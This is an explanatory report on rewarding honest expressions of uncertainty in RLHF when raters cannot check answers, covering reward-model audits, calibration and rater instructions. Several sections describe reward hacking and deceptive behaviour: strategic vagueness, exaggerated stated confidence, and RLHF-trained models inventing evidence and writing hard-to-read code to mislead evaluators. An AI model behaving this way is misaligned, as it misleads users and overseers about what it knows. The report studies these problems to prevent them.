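# How to score hedged answers when the rater cannot check whether they are correct

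## Hedged answers and raters who cannot check them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer. They often can't do so on hard questions, because the answer may be long, technical, or about something nobody has time to look up. The high score then goes to whichever answer looks right.

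A model that is only fairly sure of an answer can say how sure it is, state the answer flatly, say something too vague to be wrong, or decline to answer. Training will favour whichever of these scores best. A rater (the person or model that judges the answer) who cannot check whether it is correct has little to go on except the wording. A designer who wants the model to express doubt honestly therefore has to find a way of scoring in which doing so earns the best score, and that takes more than telling raters to be lenient with hedged answers.

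### From comparisons to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps. Raters first give feedback on sample answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a reward model to imitate those judgements by giving any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, known as the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

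The middle step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into strengths. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, for the same question, at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. A lead of one point means that raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The policy then learns to maximise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, usually the model as it stood before this stage.

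None of these steps checks whether an answer is true, so truth can affect training only through the rater's judgment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between actual correctness, the ratings that people give under time limits, and the reward model's imitation of those ratings. Experts without a time limit can usually establish actual correctness, but they cost too much for training at scale. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a conversation with Filan, the Berkeley researcher Scott Emmons compares the result to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. This raises the parents' estimate of how clean the house is, and RLHF likewise rewards answers according to the rater's estimate of them.

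### Four ways to answer when unsure

Take a question with one right answer: in what year did a certain minor railway bridge open? The policy's best answer is 1887, with probability p = 0.65 of being right. Assume that this belief is accurate, so that answers the policy holds this firmly are right 65% of the time. ("Belief" needn't mean anything grand. One rough way to measure it is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, though Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that this works only if the variation between samples mirrors the model's uncertainty.)

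The rater marks each answer correct or incorrect, accepting half of all wrong answers (a false acceptance rate of a = 0.5) and rejecting a tenth of right ones (a false rejection rate of b = 0.1). These rates are realistic. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Before the model had any RLHF, people accepted 41.0% and 46.7% of its wrong answers in two question-answering set-ups, and 29.6% of its wrong programs. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts checked an AI judge's marks for teaching videos, with some errors planted among the marks. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct marks, so a = 0.56 and b = 0.1.

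This rater accepts a flat "1887" with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.76. More generally, if a claim has probability p of being true, the rater accepts it with probability a + (1 − a − b)p, which here is 0.5 + 0.4p. The table applies this formula to the policy's four options, assuming that the vague range has a 95% chance of containing the true year and that the rater judges a range as leniently as a date.

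| Response | Example | Chance the claim is true | Chance the rater accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "1887." | 65% | 76% |
| Hedge | "1887, about 65% likely." | 65% | 76%, if the rater ignores the number |
| Vague range | "Some time in the late nineteenth century." | 95% | 88% |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | no claim | nothing to accept |

If each acceptance earns one point and everything else earns zero, the vague range scores highest and the hedge scores no better than the flat assertion. There is evidence that many raters like an assured tone, and those raters lower the hedge's score further. Abstention scores lowest by far, because even an answer with no chance of being right earns half a point on average.

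The three cautious responses tell the reader very different things. A hedge commits to a specific answer and attaches a likelihood, so a reader can use the answer and later check how well the likelihood was calibrated. Abstention withholds an answer that was more likely right than wrong. The range is true more often because it is less precise. That is fine if the policy cannot be more precise. Here it can, but it withholds "1887" because the vaguer text scores higher, which is strategic vagueness. The text would be identical in both cases, which is a large part of why vagueness is hard to police.

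Some text sounds like a hedge but is none of these. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, to a user who asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer said only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources. The rater chose the second. Its caveat would fit any question about an officeholder, so it gives almost no information about how likely "Ramaphosa" was to be right. The two answers also named different people, so the choice doesn't show that the rater liked the caveat.

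Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for hedging as a third option between answering and abstaining. They count an error as a hallucination only when the model states it confidently. A hedged error is a hypothesis for the reader to weigh, provided the hedge reflects the model's actual uncertainty about that answer. They add this condition because readers can't tell which answers are less certain if a model hedges them all equally.

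### Why a score on the wording cannot elicit doubt

If the score depends only on the question and the text of the answer, two versions of the policy, one 95% sure that the answer is 1887 and the other 30% sure, get the same score for the same text. The highest-scoring text is therefore the same for both, and both learn to write it. That text might be a flat "1887" or, if raters admire modesty, "1887, though I'm not certain". Raising the reward for hedges produces more hedging, but the hedges still carry no information about how sure the policy is.

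"Depends only on the question and the text" needs a strict reading, because in a loose sense an answer key does too: given the question, "1887" is either right or wrong. But the policy can predict the key's verdict only by working out the year, so its belief about the year is also its belief about the score. The argument applies to a score that would come out the same whether the bridge opened in 1887 or in 1891, and that is the score a rater gives who cannot check. (A reward model that happens to have memorised the opening date is really acting as a verifier.)

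There are two narrow loopholes. The first arises when several texts tie for the best score, because the policy then loses nothing by choosing among them according to its belief. Economists call this cheap talk by a sender with "transparent motives", meaning that the sender's payoff does not depend on the true state of the world. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that some outcomes of such games do not survive when the sender's payoff comes to depend slightly on the state. A tie gives the policy no incentive to be honest, and a reward model fitted to noisy human choices will rarely produce exact ties anyway.

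The penalty for drifting from the reference model also lets some honest hedging survive. Liu and colleagues show that the ideal trained policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by e^(r/τ), where r is the text's score and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model hedges 60% of the time when unsure and 10% when sure, and the flat answer scores higher by 2τ. Training multiplies the odds of the flat answer by about 7.4, so hedging drops to 17% when unsure and 1.5% when sure. The remaining honest hedging comes from the reference model, not the score, and a weaker penalty or a bigger score gap would leave less of it.

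Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a more general version of the problem. Developers can base feedback only on what they can observe, and they usually cannot observe a model's beliefs. A training objective that looks only at behaviour therefore cannot directly reward the answers the model believes. It can reward true answers, where the truth is available, and that does the job indirectly. Their example is a football referee who has to rely on the linesmen. If an infallible video review later rewards every correct call, the referee's best plan is to call whatever seems most likely, and that is honest even on the occasions when the linesmen are wrong. (Honesty here means giving one's best guess. Getting an honest probability takes a particular kind of score, a proper scoring rule.)

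So the score must depend on something that correlates with the truth. The fallible rater's verdict correlates with it weakly. The rater accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that gap of 0.4, or 1 − a − b, is all the information the verdict carries. If the rater accepted 90% of both, the verdict would carry no information. Even a large gap doesn't guarantee that a score discourages vagueness, since the one-point-per-acceptance score in the table uses these verdicts and still rewards it.

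The gap can also shrink during training. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy evaluator mistakes, which the policy cannot predict, from systematic ones, which it can learn. Honesty may remain the best strategy when mistakes are noisy, but they prove that when mistakes are learnable, every sufficiently capable policy ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe. Wen and colleagues observed something similar in human evaluators, whose false acceptance rates rose after RLHF to 65.1% and 70.2% on question answering and to 47.9% on programs, while correctness barely changed. If a in the running example rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a flat "1887" would pass 83% of the time instead of 76%, and the gap that training relies on would halve from 0.4 to 0.2.

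### Where the truth can come from

The cleanest source is a stock of questions with known answers. Here a and b are close to zero, but nobody needs the model's help with these questions, so the designer has to hope that honesty learned on them carries over to others. Friedl and colleagues prove that behaviour in training cannot guarantee this. Even if the evaluator never errs during training, a policy that reports its beliefs and a policy that predicts the evaluator's verdict can behave identically until the evaluator gets a question wrong.

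Other sources apply to the hard questions themselves. A fallible rater still helps as long as 1 − a − b is above zero. That value may be higher for a verifier, a procedure that checks the answer against evidence, than for an unaided person. Later events settle some questions. When nobody can check an answer, a designer can compare it with answers from other models or other samples. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which computes each response's reward from the answers and predictions of a whole group, without an answer key. Agreement with the group is evidence of truth only to the extent that the group is accurate.

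Which of these a designer can use depends on how hard the answer is to check. Many answers can be checked with enough money and effort. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people with web access judged 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, people from the same pool who had since had more practice were right 82.7% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Spending more money and effort gets better labels in such cases, so a designer can pay for careful checks on a sample.

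More effort doesn't always help raters catch errors, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that people grew more confident in a model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them online. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Giving such raters more time would do little to lower *a*.

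Some answers, such as forecasts, can be checked only later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check the prediction, which was off by one degree, until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot in September 1846. A later event can make an excellent label, but training has to wait for it, and by then the developer may have moved on to another model.

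Other answers can never be checked. In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a model reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and has to say whether the sun shone. If no one recorded the sunshine that day, the model may guess well from the other measurements, but no one can check its guess. The only options left are to rely on what carries over from checkable questions or to compare the guess with those of other models.

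### Calibrated and useless

The usual test of stated confidence is calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, answers given at 70% should be right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers, and a policy can be calibrated without giving the reader any information about a particular answer.

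Suppose the policy answers 100 questions about bridges. It is right on 90% of the 50 questions about famous bridges and 40% of the 50 about obscure ones, or 65% overall. If it says "65% likely" every time, it is perfectly calibrated. Matta and colleagues show this for a standard measure of calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A constant report puts every answer in one bin, where the two numbers are equal, so the error is zero. The policy is also perfectly calibrated if it says "90%" on the famous bridges and "40%" on the obscure ones. But a reader who relies only on answers with stated confidence above 80% now gets 50 answers, 45 of them right, instead of the none they would get from the constant report.

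Scoring answers on their wording alone can produce hedges that are calibrated but useless. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that end in "about 65% likely", the policy will end every answer that way, and it will pass any calibration test as long as its overall accuracy stays at 65%.

The missing property is discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 factual questions. The confidence it stated in words scored 0.559, while confidence computed from the agreement among 16 of its own samples scored 0.825. The model's behaviour contained a good deal of information about which answers were unreliable,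 but its stated confidence reflected very little of it. The difference between the two results is roughly how much a better score could improve the stated confidence.

Weak discrimination also means that abstaining to avoid errors discards many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and scored 0.71 on the same measure. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its right answers.

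Even measuring calibration requires judging which answers are correct, which the rater cannot do reliably. In the running example, the rater marks 76% of answers correct when only 65% are, so a policy with a stated confidence of 76% would appear perfectly calibrated.

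## Measuring how raters and reward models already treat hedges

The railway example relied on assumed values for *a* and *b*, and on the assumption that the rater accepts a hedged "1887" as often as a flat one. A designer can measure all three by testing the rater on questions with known answers. The rater doesn't see the answers, so these questions stand in for the ones that nobody can check.

### The matched-pair audit

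The test uses several hundred such questions, as close as possible in subject and difficulty to those the policy will face. Each question has a right answer and a plausible wrong answer, both written in three tones: plain ("1887"), hedged ("I'm not sure, but I think it was 1887") and emphatic ("It was definitely 1887"). The rater judges these answers under the same time limit and instructions as in training, and the experimenter records how many of each kind the rater accepts. A reward model can score all six versions of a question, but a person should see only one, because anyone who sees the same answer in two tones will guess what the test is about.

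The matching matters because hedged answers are wrong more often in ordinary model output. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. A rater who marked down those hedged answers might just have been treating the hedge as a sign of error, with good reason. In the audit, a hedge is not a sign of error, because hedged answers are right exactly as often as plain ones. The emphatic version controls for length, since it adds words as a hedge does but doesn't express doubt.

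The numbers in this table are invented. The last column uses the formula from the railway example, a + (1 − a − b)p, with p = 0.65.

| Tone | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | b | a | 1 − a − b | Accepted when p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Hedged | 72% | 32% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 58% |
| Emphatic | 92% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 81% |

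Each tone gets its own *a* and *b*. This imaginary rater tells right from wrong equally well in plain and hedged answers (the gap is 0.40 in both rows), but its acceptance rate is 18 points lower for hedged answers, whether they are right or wrong. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose 18 points by hedging, however unsure it was. The rater accepts emphatic answers more often, especially wrong ones, so it tells right from wrong less well among them (the gap narrows to 0.32).

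Which result is good depends on how the designer will use the verdicts. If they will only serve as labels in another scoring rule, *a* and *b* should be the same in every tone. If acceptance is itself the reward, hedging should make a right answer less likely to be accepted and a wrong one more likely. Suppose the rater accepted 80% of hedged right answers and 60% of hedged wrong ones. Compared with the plain row, hedging would then lower acceptance by 10 points for right answers and raise it by 10 for wrong ones, so it would increase the expected reward whenever p was below 0.5. A rater who can't tell right from wrong at all cannot produce this pattern, because the same tone then scores best at every p.

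Reward models give scores instead of verdicts, so for them the same standard becomes an ordering. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) hold in *One Bias After Another* that a reward model competent at a task should score the unhedged right answer highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the unhedged wrong answer. A designer can test this by counting, for example, how often a hedged right answer outscores an unhedged wrong one.

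Two practical points can spoil an audit. One is the number of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes nearly 400 independent judgements per tone, and that is for wrong answers alone. The other is the choice of hedge. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it. They said yes 72% of the time for "I'm fairly confident it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". An audit that pools such phrases in one "hedged" row averages over very different messages. (Plain statements got 86%, nearly as much as emphatic ones, so people hear an answer with no hedge as a confident one.)

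### Reward models mark hedges down

Early evidence comes from partial versions of this audit. Zhou and colleagues took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and had it score replies to questions about capital cities, each containing only an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters pick the plain one 99.7% of the time.

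The data behind that reward model show a far milder preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model seems to have amplified this slight preference into a heavy penalty, though it was scoring opening phrases with no answers after them, which are unusual input for a reward model. Without right or wrong answers, the experiment can't be used to estimate *a* or *b*.

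Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects an answer's score. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better, and compared two copies of each. One copy had a high confidence score appended (7 to 10 out of 10, such as "Confidence: 9") and the other a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, for both the better and the worse answers.

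The most recent audit comes closest to the full design. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on right and wrong answers to four sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong answers significantly more often than the reverse, which is the opposite of the proposed ordering. Hedging the right answer also cut the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the same OpenAssistant model, but the other four were much newer and had the same bias, so the bias has persisted as reward models have improved.

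### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs to training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model. Neither needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on preference pairs with confidence scores attached. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

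where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The first term is small when the chosen answer scores better with high confidence than with low, and the second when the rejected answer scores better with low confidence.

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score r̂ for what is left, and then pays

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

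where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and Δ is a running average of recent scores. Stated confidence works as a stake. At s = 0 the policy gets exactly Δ, whatever it answered. At s = 1 the answer's distance from the average doubles, up or down.

Because this stake is linear, exaggerating raises the expected reward. If the running average is 2 and, by the policy's estimate, its answer has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 1, stating 60% gives an average reward of 2.24, while stating 100% gives 2.4. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a policy that fully optimised it would state only 0% or 100%.

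Both repairs still improved calibration. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, calibration error was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C, with accuracy close to 77% in all three cases. Discrimination hardly changed, at 0.582, 0.557 and 0.584 respectively. On the science questions of SciQ, calibration error fell from 0.068 to about 0.03 with both repairs, but discrimination also fell, from 0.651 to 0.612 with PPO-M and 0.589 with PPO-C. When Mistral-7B reasoned step by step on SciQ, its discrimination rose from 0.579 to 0.658 with PPO-M and 0.695 with PPO-C. The repairs reliably reduced excess confidence, but only sometimes made the confidence more informative about individual answers.

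Even with better tuning, the policy would learn to state how likely its answer is to win approval, because without an answer key, a "good" answer is one that the raters chose or that the reward model scores highly. That likelihood is close to the chance of being right when raters can check the answer, but it may not be when they can't.

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers h that it computes from a text just before producing a score. To get a direction d that represents hedging, they average h over hedged texts, subtract the average over matching plain texts, and scale the result to length 1. They then replace h with h − α(d·h)d, which at α = 1 removes the component of h along d. The edit reduced the penalty on hedges in all five models and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. The edited models scored plain answers higher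 on questions where they ranked the plain right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked the options wrongly.

That pattern reflects the reward model's uncertainty rather than the policy's, even though it looks like what the designer wants. If the policy can correctly say when the bridge opened but the reward model can't recognise the right date, the edited score can still favour a hedge. The edit can also remove too much. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured (low, medium or high) and whether the model had picked the right answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where half-strength removal left it at 0.35.

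*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias of a reward model tends to shift training pressure towards another. Here the other bias is likely to involve length, because models can write longer answers when unsure, as they hedge, qualify and elaborate. A penalty on length may therefore also penalize hedges, and a bonus for hedges may encourage padding. After any such correction, the designer should repeat the audit in all three tones and check length as well.

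### Does the bias depend on whether the rater can check?

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) seems to show that people have no such bias. It introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedged or emphatic phrases to answers that people have already marked right or wrong. Five language models judged the answers. In the question-answering half of the benchmark, each judge also saw a reference answer. The rates below are for three of the judges on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

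| Judge | a, plain | a, hedged | b, plain | b, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 13% | 5% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 11% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8% | 12% | 14% | 12% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers once they were hedged, even though it had been given the correct answer. GPT-4o rejected them less often, and GPT-4-turbo leaned slightly the other way. The choice of hedging phrases may explain part of the effect. EMBER samples hedges by how often models use them, and the second most common in its source list is "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could easily take for an abstention.

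The human judges, who also had reference answers, were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% on emphatic ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because three people judged each tone on only 100 answers. Roughly 15 of those would have been wrong if the sample matched the whole benchmark, which is far too few to measure *a*. Overall accuracy can also hide a bias, because a judge who rejects three more right answers and three more wrong ones gets the same score. Agreement between the judges dropped on hedged answers, from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Still, a penalty as large as Llama-3-8B's would have shown up.

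Raters who had no reference answer behaved differently. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The crowdworkers reported errors in 7.1% of cautious answers, while the researchers found them in 12.5% of those they checked. For assertive answers, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. If every error the crowdworkers reported was real and the subset was typical, they missed 43% of the faulty cautious answers, 91% of the faulty assertive ones, and 79% of the faulty ones written with no instruction about tone.

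These rates don't cleanly measure how *a* varies with tone, because the cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers could have checked the answers, since their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but evidently many didn't, or didn't do it well. Separately, annotators who scored answers for overall quality penalized refusals more than any other fault, and factual errors much less, which works against abstention as well as hedging.

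The two findings about people are compatible. Tone seems to matter little when the answer is on the screen and a great deal when checking takes effort. But the studies used different tasks, raters and texts, so comparing them suggests this explanation without proving it. The explanation fails for language models, at least in its simple form, because Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o rejected hedged answers even when they had a reference answer. In the other half of EMBER, judges picked the better of two responses to an instruction, with no reference. Hedging only the correct response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%, a smaller effect than with references, and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. But some of those tasks, such as converting five seconds to milliseconds, were easy enough for a capable judge to check without help.

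A designer can find out why a particular rater penalizes hedges by running the audit twice, with and without the answer key. If the penalty disappears with the key, the rater is using tone as a substitute for checking, and better ways of checking should help. If it remains, the rater is treating the hedge itself as a fault. Clearer instructions may fix that, or the designer can remove the hedge before the rater sees the answer, as PPO-C does with stated confidence.

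### Whether training teaches the policy to mislead

A policy in training can find new ways to look right that have nothing to do with tone, and a fixed set of test answers will miss them. The best-known evidence is the increase in false acceptance that Wen and colleagues measured. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. On reading questions, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs than on those written before training, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

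How far this applies to ordinary training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they regard as major bugs in the code. The reading questions concern stories of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but during training the policy received only the first 482, which usually left out the information it needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the policy's argument but none of the story, so they could not check any answer. Under these conditions, the policy could learn almost nothing except how to persuade.

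Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments. They gave both models the full story, used a newer policy model with a context window long enough to hold it, and added reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead.

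So Wen and colleagues' result is poor evidence about what RLHF does by default. It is more relevant to the problem of this report, since a reward model without the story is like a rater who cannot check. One defence of the original design is that it imitates people who have no time to read the source. Even then, the outcome isn't certain. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing text again but kept their newer policy and the reasoning step, accuracy ended up much lower than with full stories, but it did not fall as the reward rose.

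One audit before training therefore isn't enough. At intervals during training, the designer should have experts check a sample of the policy's own answers and compare their verdicts with the rater's. If *a* rises while *b* stays the same, the policy is getting better at passing off wrong answers as correct, even if the original six versions of each question still produce the same table.

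## Writing instructions for raters who cannot check the answer

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a document on how the company wants its models to behave. For questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, the draft ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, the programmer Willison (2024) described the document as guidelines for RLHF, which suggests that raters could apply the ranking.

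A rater needs an answer key to apply this ranking. Suppose the two answers are "1887" and "1887, about 65% likely". The flat answer ranks higher if the bridge opened in 1887, and the hedged one ranks higher if it didn't, but a rater without a key doesn't know which is the case. In practice, the rater will ask whether 1887 sounds right and, if it does, prefer the flat answer.

Even with an answer key, the ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a confident right answer earns 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, abstaining 2, a hedged wrong answer 1, and a confident wrong answer 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, stating it confidently earns 4p on average, hedging earns 1 + 2p, and abstaining earns 2. Hedging's average is always halfway between the other two, so it never beats both. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 4 points, hedging has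 the highest average for p between 0.5 and 0.83. At p = 0.65, it earns 2.3 points, compared with 2 for abstaining and 1.2 for answering confidently.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI (2025) kept the ranking in its October 2025 version but warned that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, the model should express doubt when this would or should affect what the user does, and do so more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. By default, it should use phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request. OpenAI's worked examples make fewer distinctions than the ranking. On a hard mathematics problem, giving up and giving a hedged wrong answer both count as "minor issues".

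In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz objected to the 2024 draft, arguing that models should express uncertainty as probabilities and confidence intervals, and that "I don't know" is a poor answer from a model that knows more than the user. He has a point about training, because nobody can compare "I think" with an outcome until someone decides what number it stands for. A designer could train the model on percentages and still let it use ordinary phrases with users.

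OpenAI replaced the 2025 text on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. People who write examples for raters can easily make the same mistake, for instance by using an uncertain drug dose, which everyone agrees a model should hedge. Raters need examples like the bridge, where the answer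 sounds plausible and they cannot tell whether it is true.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty. But both companies are describing how a model's words should relate to its beliefs. Raters see only the words, so they couldn't apply either passage if it were pasted into their guidelines.

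### One answer under three instructions

Guidelines might tell raters to **prefer the more helpful answer** when they score the hedged answer from the running example, "1887, about 65% likely". Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did something close to this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, because they wanted to test a training method, not prescribe a definition. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the word can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so checking raters for consistency won't reveal the problem.

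A rater who wants an answer they can act on will probably prefer a date stated without a hedge. If raters choose the unhedged date over the hedged one 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 0.41 points higher, regardless of how confident the policy was, so the policy learns to drop the hedge.

If the designer overcorrects and tells raters to prefer answers that admit uncertainty, the policy learns to hedge even the dates it reliably gets right, and "possibly the late nineteenth century" may score as well as "about 65% likely". Users do complain about such hedging, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update, shaped by user feedback, that reduced both unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. These complaints can show that a model adds too many caveats, but they may not show which ones were needed.

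A better instruction doesn't ask for a preference at all:

*Write down the claim the answer makes and the probability it gives for that claim. Then write your own probability that the claim is true. If you have no basis for one, write "cannot tell".*

For the hedged answer, the rater records the claim ("opened in 1887"), the confidence the answer states (65%), and either their own probability that the claim is true or "cannot tell". A formula chosen in advance turns these entries into a score, for example by deducting the squared difference between the two probabilities. Under that formula, the policy does best by stating the average of the probabilities that raters would give.

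Whether this produces honesty depends on what raters do when they cannot tell if an answer is right. Suppose they can work out the truth for 40% of answers, equally often for right and wrong ones, and write 50% for the rest if the form demands a number. For answers that are right with probability p, their average rating is then 0.4p + 0.3. If they may write "cannot tell" and the designer leaves those answers unscored, the average is p. The table shows what the policy learns to write in each case.

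| Instruction | Policy is 95% sure | Policy is 65% sure | Policy is 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more helpful answer | "1887." | "1887." | "1887." |
| Prefer answers that admit uncertainty | "1887, but I can't be certain." | "1887, but I can't be certain." | "1887, but I can't be certain." |
| Give a probability every time | "1887, 68% likely." | "1887, 56% likely." | "1887, 42% likely." |
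| Give a probability or "cannot tell" | "1887, 95% likely." | "1887, 65% likely." | "1887, 30% likely." |

In the third row, the policy has learned to express confidence that reflects the raters' ignorance as well as its own uncertainty. The raters' numbers can be noisy without causing this problem, as long as they are right on average.

The policy can still exploit the better instruction by arguing persuasively for its answer, which raises the raters' numbers. A designer can prevent this by showing raters only the claim, such as "The bridge opened in 1887", but that also hides any evidence that could help them check it.

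### The "cannot tell" option

The same assumption can explain the rater in the running example. Suppose this rater recognises the truth for 40% of answers and guesses on the rest, accepting five out of six. The rater will then accept 50% of wrong answers (0.6 × 5/6) and reject 10% of right ones (0.6 × 1/6), which are the values of *a* and *b* assumed so far. Out of 100 answers, 65 of them right, a rater who had to give a verdict on every answer would make 24 mistakes. With a "cannot tell" option, the designer would get 40 verdicts, all correct, and would know which 60 answers needed another check. The option helps less if the errors have a different cause, such as a convincing wrong answer, because a rater who is convinced will not write "cannot tell".

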